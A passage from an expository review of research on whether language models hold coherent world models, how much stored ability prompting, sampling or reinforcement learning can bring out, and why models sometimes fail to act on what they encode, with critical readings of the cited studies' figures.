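The drop to 69% may mean that the first network failed on almost every route with a detour. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two-thirds of such routes would have no detour.

The second network is a good reason to treat incoherence as a matter of degree. It failed the test of matching continuations half the time, but it still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. The test is strict because a single continuation is enough to make two routes count as mismatched, if the network gives every step of it more than a 1% probability after one route but not after the other.

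The variety of the random routes seems to have helped the second network more than its larger size and additional data did. A network of the same size, trained on 31 million routes close to the shortest, also broke down when there were detours. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games continued to play legally after they replaced some of its moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts rarely get into strange positions, so their games contain little evidence about what to do in such positions.

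They also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it was consistent only 21% of the time about which further clues were allowed. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the result shows that a model can score perfectly on a task and still be inconsistent in this way.

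### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Detours change the situation but leave the task the same. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means no error). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

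**F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²**

A network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples to learn this, but this network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, a formula that doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

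A search for a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no law, so the five formulas don't necessarily mean that the network had learned five laws. The poor predictions are better evidence, and they show that the network couldn't easily apply whatever it had learned about orbits to forces.

The study also tested networks trained on Othello by fine-tuning them to output the board. When a network output the wrong board, that board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that these networks often recover "enough of" the board to find the next legal move, which is all their training required. Networks that did better on a general test of whether they used the board when learning new tasks also did better on specific tasks, such as working out which player had more discs.

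Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure with orbits came largely from the network's design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close in space. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out the force. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates directly and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

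What the network learned then depended on how much of the orbit it could use. When it could use the last 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the probe's R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton later explained them with forces.

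It isn't surprising that the force appears when the network has just two positions to work with. Over a short time step,

**next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²**

so a network that predicts the next position well has little choice but to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler setting, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and they tested what a probe could read rather than whether the network could learn a new task. Their results show that this kind of network can represent Newtonian forces, but not that it would pass the test that the earlier network failed.

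The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. So a network can lack Newton's law and still have a coherent model that is better for its task. The Keplerian network would be at a disadvantage if a second star passed by, because the planet would no longer follow the ellipse but would still obey Newton's law. Whether a world model is good enough depends on which changes it has to handle.

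### Purpose, wording and noise

Researchers know the map of Manhattan and the law of gravity, so they can check a network against them. Most requests to a language model have no known state to check against. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, propose treating the user's purpose as the hidden state. Two prompts with the same purpose should produce the same range of answers, just as two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and prompts with different purposes should produce different ranges.

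They divide the variation in a model's numerical answers into three parts:

**total variation = variation between purposes + variation between wordings of the same purpose + variation between answers to the same prompt**

The last part, model noise, includes both random token choices and real uncertainty about the answer. Kunievsky and Evans tested five models on 15 everyday questions. Each question had three versions with different purposes, such as three incomes in a question about tax. They made 50 wordings of each question by having GPT-4o mini translate it through other languages and back, and collected 50 answers to every prompt. GPT-4o mini also checked that the meaning hadn't changed, so some of the variation they attribute to wording could come from shifts in meaning that it missed.

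| Question | Model | Purpose | Wording | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax on a given income | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Trucks needed for a given number of boxes | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Trucks needed for a given number of boxes | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| Travel time from a given city to Sydney | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 9.2% | 90.7% |
| Travel time from a given city to Sydney | Gemma 3 27B | 1.1% | 37.9% | 61.0% |

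A large share of noise isn't necessarily a fault. The question about Sydney doesn't say how the person will travel, so a model can reasonably make different assumptions each time. A small share for purpose may also be correct if the true answers hardly differ, as they would for travel from Boston and from New York. But a 38% share for wording is hard to defend, because it means the answer depends heavily on how the user phrased the question. The largest model usually responded most to purpose relative to wording, though often by a modest margin.

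It is less clear that this measures a model of the world. Suppose a model always said that a person owes half their income in tax. All of the variation in its answers would come from purpose, so it would get a perfect score, but the answers would be wrong. Kunievsky and Evans accept that they measure consistency, not correctness. They give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020 and asked about 2023. It might consistently give outdated answers, and they would still credit it with a coherent world model. That seems fair for a model that describes a past economy accurately, but their measure can't distinguish that model from one that has made up a simple rule.

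A low score can still reveal missing knowledge of the world. The smaller Llama model's estimate of the number of trucks barely changed between 150 boxes and 1,000. It may well have understood the request, but it didn't reliably apply the fact that more boxes need more trucks. A model with a high score can tell requests apart and answer each consistently, but its answers could still be wrong. For example, it could make the same mistake about the tax rule every time it explains the tax letter, however the user words the request.

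## How much ability can a better prompt bring out?

A model that keeps getting the same tax rule wrong may never have learned the rule, or it may have learned it but be unable to recall it when a user asks in an ordinary way. If most mistakes are failures of recall, the case for inferring that a model can produce what it can represent is much stronger, because the model already has the knowledge and someone only has to find a way to bring it out.

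### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Take the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two test **encoding**, meaning whether the model has stored the fact. The model reads the passage that leads up to the fact in the Wikipedia article, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
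- Four test **recall**, without the passage. Two direct questions ask in different words where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse questions ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- Four test **recognition**, by offering the right answer to each recall question alongside three plausible wrong ones.

The researchers asked 13 models every question eight times, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million responses. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either encoding test without thinking, and as known if it passed all four recall questions.

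Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Size helped more with storing facts than with recalling them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model didn't encode fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of errors. In their August 2026 summary, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona conclude that the bottleneck is shifting from acquiring knowledge to using it.

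Rare facts show this most clearly. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least and most visited Wikipedia pages.

| | Least visited fifth of pages | Most visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Improvement in recall with thinking | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

The study also gives a new explanation of the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model stores the connection in both directions but fails to recall it, whereas researchers had often thought it was stored in only one direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and thinking cut this gap from nine points to two. When the models only had to pick the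 right answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The study's conclusion seems likely, though a model can sometimes pass a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options.

Thinking improves factual answers, which expert personas mostly failed to do. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts they didn't encode. These facts need no chain of reasoning, so the most likely explanation is that thinking helps the model find what it has stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identify two ways this happens: the extra tokens let the model do more computation, and writing down related facts primes it to recall the right one. They also found that if the model invents a related fact while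 thinking, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that the models don't do their best reasoning about stored facts by default.

The 95–98% figure calls for caution. "Encoded" here means that the model produced the fact after reading a passage that averaged 116 words and led straight up to it, not that anyone found the fact inside the network. That is a very favourable prompt, and a user who could supply it would probably already have the article. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that were easy to guess, but the passage can still narrow down the possible answers. The figure therefore measures capability in the Codex paper's generous sense.

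Second, the scoring is more lenient for encoding than for recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tests but all four recall questions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing any question, whatever its format. It would be scored as encoding 99% of facts but recalling only 66%, a gap of 33 points that comes entirely from the scoring. A model tends to pass or fail questions about the same fact together, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it may account for part of the reported gap. The comparison between direct and reverse questions doesn't have this problem, because each direction has two questions.

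### Success in at least one of many attempts

Ability at mathematics or programming is harder to test in this way, because there is no single stored sentence to complete. Researchers usually let the model try many times instead. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

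**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If two of ten attempts are correct, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A tempting shortcut is to take the 20% success rate and calculate 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%. Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is biased. On average it gives too low a figure.

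Pass@k can make a very weak ability look respectable. Codex had a 0.5% chance of writing one function in its test correctly in a single attempt, which gives it about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Over the whole test, allowing 100 attempts per problem instead of one raised Codex's score from 28.8% to 70.2%.

Multiple attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the successful ones. A further fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used each problem's own tests to choose among 100 attempts. When they instead chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A programmer without tests would therefore miss most of the gain from generating 100 attempts.

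### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming came from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Since the model learns only from text it wrote itself, people have asked whether this training adds any ability or just makes existing ability easier to bring out.

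In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During another training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

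A model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that the training adds no new reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, known as *distillation*, did raise its success rate at every number of attempts.

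In the best-known reply, ProRL (2025), researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve problems the original could not. Chen Yang (2026) retested this model and others in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* and found problems with the evidence on both sides.

One problem is the limit on answer length. With an 8,000-token limit, the original model behind ProRL ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its attempts on a mixed set of problems, compared with 2% for ProRL, and every unfinished attempt counted as wrong. There is also a statistical problem. Chen Yang tested nine trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one showed a statistically supported switch from doing better than its original to doing worse, and that support disappeared after correction for the number of tests.

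Chen Yang then gave four trained models and their originals 128 attempts at each of 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows each trained model's lead over its original in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5 billion parameters) | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion) | +7.6 | −2.0 |
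| AceReason (7 billion) | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The losses for the two smaller models are unlikely to be due to chance, so even ProRL solved slightly fewer of these problems than the original model. The larger models had no such loss.

ProRL's training made the model much better at some problems and much worse at others, which the averages don't show. The original model solved two of the problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. On average, training helped with hard problems. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the original model could solve, on which the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. It usually still failed on these when Chen Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long. Someone who tested only the trained model on these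 problems would wrongly conclude that it had never learned from its training data how to solve them.

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their originals and divided each change in first-attempt score into three parts. *Finishing* means answering before the tokens run out, and *reliability* means being right once finished. *Reach* is the gain from solving problems that the original got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems that the original solved and the trained model got wrong in all eight. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, only 3.5% held up when Shan Yang ran them again or read the answers.

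When the token limit was tight, the trained models did better mostly because they finished more of their answers. On problems that favoured them at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original models' score rose from 44% to 80% when they had 64,000, above the trained models' 68%. When the originals already had room to finish, training mostly made success more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. Counting a problem as beyond a model after only eight failures should overstate how many problems training made newly solvable, so the small figure is strong evidence that there were few. But the largest model had 32 billion parameters, and all the originals had already learned to think at length, so the result may not apply to leading models with far more training.

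Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this training rarely reaches new problems. A common method scores each answer by comparing its reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem:

**advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)**

If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get all eight answers in a group wrong 99.2% of the time.

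They found problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts and had it study a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them before training resumed. They did this three times. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So reinforcement learning can be part of a process that adds ability, although here the new ideas came from the stronger model.

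Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can build new skills out of old ones. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models had to combine facts from their training with facts in the prompt. Those that had only studied examples of the combined task scored 90% on familiar material and 18% on new material. Reinforcement learning closed this gap, but only if the model had first mastered each half of the task separately. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve longer versions and use solution structures absent from their training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning partway through a model's original training improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

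This evidence mostly supports the view that reinforcement learning makes existing ability easier to reach. But that ability may be of little practical use if the original model succeeds only once in several hundred attempts.

### Getting more from the same weights

If a model already has the ability, we should be able to bring it out without training. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by changing only how the model chooses its answer. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

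This differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which favours the most likely token at each step. Suppose a proof can begin in two ways. The first leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, and the second leads to two solutions with probabilities of 30% each, or 60% in total. If only the first step's probabilities are raised to the fourth power, the model chooses the second beginning 84% of the time. If the probabilities of whole solutions are raised to the fourth power instead, it chooses the first beginning 61% of the time, because that beginning leads to the most likely single solution. There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeatedly rewriting the answer from a random point and using the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the change.

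They compared this method, *power sampling*, with reinforcement learning that used mathematics problems for training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, the programming test from the Codex paper.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Less random at each step | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
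| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the first model, making each step less random produced two-thirds of the mathematics gain from reinforcement learning, and power sampling produced most of the rest. The Phi results make power sampling look better than it should, because reinforcement learning barely helped that model in mathematics and made it worse at programming. Power sampling also generates almost nine times as many tokens. But it uses no training, worked examples or answer key, so the extra correct answers must have come from what the model had already learned.

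### How much information it takes to unlock a task

LIMA, a 2023 paper, made a broader version of this claim, called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mainly teaches the model which style and format to use with people. The main evidence was that training on 1,000 examples was enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep rising well after the first few training examples, and that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely enough to settle the question.

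Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, as

**the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model's weights**

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights, so all three can be compared by length. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a trained model is available. No one can calculate the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

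Prompts can bring out a lot of ability with very little information. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the base model Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without such help, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Just 499 bytes raised the smaller Olmo3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

The highest scores could require much longer programs. The base model SmolLM3 reached its best score in school mathematics only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of the model itself, so the program amounted to a new set of weights. After the developers trained the model further, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, although that training had included practice problems for the same test. The hypothesis therefore holds well for good performance on these tasks,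 but less well for the best.

### When the prompt contains the missing knowledge

nost's complaint, that a prompted score measures the prompt writer as well as the model, applies to even a short hint. The words "try 83" would let a model factor 8,051, and the number itself takes only seven bits. The writer can also supply an answer without knowing it. If someone tries 1,000 prompts on one multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right about 250 times, and keeping one of those prompts proves nothing.

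It can also be unclear what a longer prompt contributes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models generally did better on MATH-500 when the worked examples in the prompt contained longer reasoning. The longer examples could have taught the models a method or just led them to write more. On harder problems, examples sometimes limited how long the models reasoned, so the developers left the examples out.

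The simplest control is to fix the prompt and then test it on questions that weren't used to choose it. A hint such as "try 83" would be useless for the next number. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs meet much of this standard, because one program has to handle every question in the test. But the researchers don't count the work of finding the program, and a person may put a lot of knowledge into that search.

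Another control is to give the same help to a network that lacks the knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried their methods on a version of Olmo3 7B with random weights, and its best score in school mathematics was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the base model. If the programs had contained the mathematics, the random network should have done better. Similarly, in the recall study, thinking helped much less with facts that the model hadn't encoded.

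Researchers can also remove the person entirely. In power sampling, the only outside help is a few settings, and when a model thinks, it writes the helpful text itself. These results and Barnes's check of whether the prompt would also help a human are the best answer to the objection. None of these controls covers a long collaboration with an expert, like the one behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

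### Right answers that never come out

Even unlimited attempts may not bring out everything a model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. Then they compared how well different methods ranked the answers, using as their measure of knowledge

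**K = share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one ranks higher**

Some methods used only what an outsider could observe, such as the probability of each answer or the model's response when asked whether the answer was true. The internal method was a probe, which read the model's activity while it processed a question and a proposed answer. The probe ranked answers better than any outside method for all three models and all four subjects. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

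One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. Gemma never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, so its K was 1, compared with 0.375 for the model's own probabilities.

For 9% of all questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have a probability below 1%. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts very probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing on each attempt, so a user is unlikely to get it by trying again.

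The researchers trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, so it could have learned shortcuts. But its correct examples were the model's own first choices, so if it had learned to favour likely answers, it would have ranked these very unlikely answers low. A high ranking is also weaker evidence than a correct answer. With only four wrong candidates, for instance, a random ranking would put the right answer first a fifth of the time.

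The models' ability to recognise correct answers was of limited use because they never produced many of the answers they could have recognised. They answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they chose the most likely token at each step. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

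Gekhman and colleagues worded each question only one way and didn't have the model think before answering, so another prompt might have brought out some of the missing answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge which seems visible only inside a model may come out in the right context. For the question about the B58 bus, that context might be a paragraph about Volvo's vehicles, but a user who doesn't know who made the bus has no reason to supply one.

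## Do models act on what they know about a task?

Gemma never produced the answer "Volvo Buses", so only a probe could show that it had the information. In other cases, a model writes the right course of action in its own output, or gives it when asked, and then does something else. These cases are a harder test of the claim that models use what they know. The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between how often a model states or encodes the right course of action and how often it takes it.

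### Calculating which button to press

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a version of the slot-machine problem with coloured buttons in place of machines. Each button pays a random reward around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Someone who always presses the best button so far may miss a better one, but trying other buttons can waste turns. A standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) balances these risks by giving every button a value and pressing the one with the highest:

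**value = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(total presses) / presses of this button)**

The second term is large for a button the player has rarely pressed and infinite for one they have never pressed, so under this rule the player starts by pressing every button once.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the values and press a button accordingly. Over 64 games, 87% of its calculations gave the highest value to the right button, which the researchers counted as correct (an appendix gives 89%). But the model mostly made the *greedy* choice, pressing the best button it had already tried.

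The paper gives two figures for how often the model made a greedy choice after a correct calculation, 64% in the introduction and 58% in the results section, which also reports 21% correct choices. The two greedy figures may be percentages of different totals. The 87% for correct calculations is the total of one row in a grid of outcomes, and if 58% and 21% are entries in that row, they are shares of all presses. Greedy choices would then follow about 67% of the correct calculations, and correct choices about 24%. On either reading, the model pressed the right button after no more than about a quarter of its correct calculations.

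In one published response, Gemma2 had pressed green seven times and blue four times. It wrote down the rule and estimated values of 1.47 for green and 1.17 for blue. Both were too low (the rule gives about 1.62 and 1.59) but in the right order. It correctly gave the untried buttons a value of infinity and added "We'll explore these later". Then it wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green.

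By definition, every greedy mistake was of this kind, because once a player has tried all the buttons, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, and pressing it counts as correct. The measured gap therefore consists largely of one error, not trying new buttons, which the model could repeat many times in the same game. The model needed little arithmetic to know the right answer in these cases, since it only had to give an untried button the highest value. When the researchers started each game by pressing every button once, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as UCB.

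The experiment still shows that a model can have knowledge without using it. The rule, the values and the wrong choice all appear in the same text, so the mismatch is visible without a probe.

### Splitting a bad move into two parts

A player can also choose badly because it misunderstands the situation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such mistakes from failures to act on correct information. They recorded 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, moved through a small maze drawn in text. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, the model was shown the whole grid and chose to go up, down, left or right.

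Okcu and colleagues trained probes to read the model's location in the maze, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its internal activity. Together the probes give a probability for every possible state, and the researchers treated these probabilities as the model's belief. They also used the model's moves to estimate how much it values each state, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The *regret* of a move is the value lost by not making the best move.

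Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the model is in cell A and a 40% chance that it is in cell B. Going up is worth 2 from A and nothing from B, while going left is worth nothing from A and 2 from B. The model goes left, which is worth 0.8 on average. Someone who knew the right cell would always get 2, so the expected regret is 1.2. It has two parts:

- Going up is worth 1.2 on average, so it is the better move given the uncertainty. Going left instead loses 0.4, which is the **belief-action gap**.
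- Knowing the cell would raise the average from 1.2 to 2. This 0.8 is the **value of perfect information**.

The first part measures how badly the move fits the estimated belief, and the second measures the loss due to the uncertainty itself. The table gives the averages when the model had to move immediately and when it could think first. The last two columns cover only states that were not used to train the probes.

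| | All decisions, before thinking | All decisions, after thinking | New states, before thinking | New states, after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret (the sum) | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

The belief-action gap made up 69% of the regret before thinking and 46% after. The gap fell by 43%, but total regret fell by only 15% because the value of perfect information rose. Anyone who looked only at total regret would therefore underestimate how much better the moves fitted the estimated beliefs after thinking.

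The probes read the last three tokens of the prompt in one case and of the thinking in the other, so the rise in the other part doesn't necessarily mean that thinking made the model less certain of its location. By the end of its thinking, the model's activity may mostly concern its next move, and the model can still look back at the grid in the prompt.

Both estimates behind the split are weak. The probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before thinking and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing among the 39 cells. Its top prediction was within one step of the correct cell in 95.5% of cases before thinking and 60.8% after, but in a maze, a one-step error can change whether there is a wall to the left. The probes for the key and the door were much more accurate, at 100% before thinking and about 89% after.

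In new states, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the moves gpt-oss-20b chose before thinking and 45.2% of those it chose after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. A large gap may therefore mean that the value model is wrong about what gpt-oss-20b prefers, rather than that gpt-oss-20b acted against its own preferences. The value model also learned from gpt-oss-20b's own moves, so it measures how consistent those moves are rather than how good they are. If gpt-oss-20b always walked into the same wall, the estimated gap there could be close to zero. Because the researchers fitted separate value models before and after thinking, some of the reported change may come from differences between the value models.

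Simpler evidence, which doesn't depend on the probes or the value model, comes from three decisions in which gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall. When the researchers separately asked whether the direction it had chosen was blocked, the model correctly answered yes each time. Three cases can't show how common this is, and the model may have checked only when asked, as with the faulty instructions for repairing programs.

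### Readable information and used information

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

Okcu and colleagues used a trained program to estimate how settled gpt-oss-20b was on a move from the model's activity over its last 12 tokens of thinking. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true figure, compared with 0.64 for estimates based on the length of the thinking. But pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity over those tokens with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8% of the time.

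Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added one sentence to the model's thinking, saying that its second-favourite move was correct. The model then switched to that move at least 90% of the time, except when it already gave the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability of 95% or more. In those cases, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

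The failed edits show that being able to read information from a network's activity doesn't guarantee that we can control its behaviour by editing that information. They don't prove that the model ignored the information, because an edit in one place may not be enough, as in Othello-GPT.

The opposite mistake is to credit the network with work that the probe does. A powerful enough probe could read the factors 83 and 97 from any network that represents the number 8,051, because the probe could do the factoring itself. Most researchers use simple probes to limit this problem, but even a simple probe is trained on labelled examples and can learn something from them that the model never learned.

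In a separate maze with four rooms, a value model that took gpt-oss-20b's internal activity as input predicted 45.4% of gpt-oss-20b's own moves when trained on them, and 96.0% of the best moves when trained on those instead. The activity contained enough information to find the best move. But the training labels gave the best moves directly, so the value model may have learned much of the skill of finding them itself.

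### Medical emergencies that the output misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 400 short medical cases. Doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 benign. The model's responses caught 65 of the hazards (45.1%), even though a probe trained on its internal activity separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

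AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff used to separate the two groups. For example, a doctor who ranked patients perfectly by urgency but sent only the sickest few to hospital would have an AUROC of 100% and still miss most of the emergencies.

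The 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues report compares two different measures. They subtract the share of hazards that Qwen's output caught (45.1%) from an AUROC (98.2%). For a yes-or-no output, AUROC is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of benign cases cleared. Qwen cleared 84.4% of the benign cases, so its output has an AUROC of about 65%, and the gap on that scale is about 33 points.

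Even that figure is too large, for two reasons. First, to check whether a response had caught the hazard, the study used a program that searched for words connected with emergencies. Improving the program raised the measured share of hazards caught from 45.1% to 72.9%, so about half of the apparent misses were scoring errors.

Second, the probe could do well without detecting hazards. A doctor wrote half of the 400 cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients. The doctor's cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages contained 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe probably detected some real signs of danger as well, but the 98.2% can't be taken as a measure of Qwen's medical knowledge alone.

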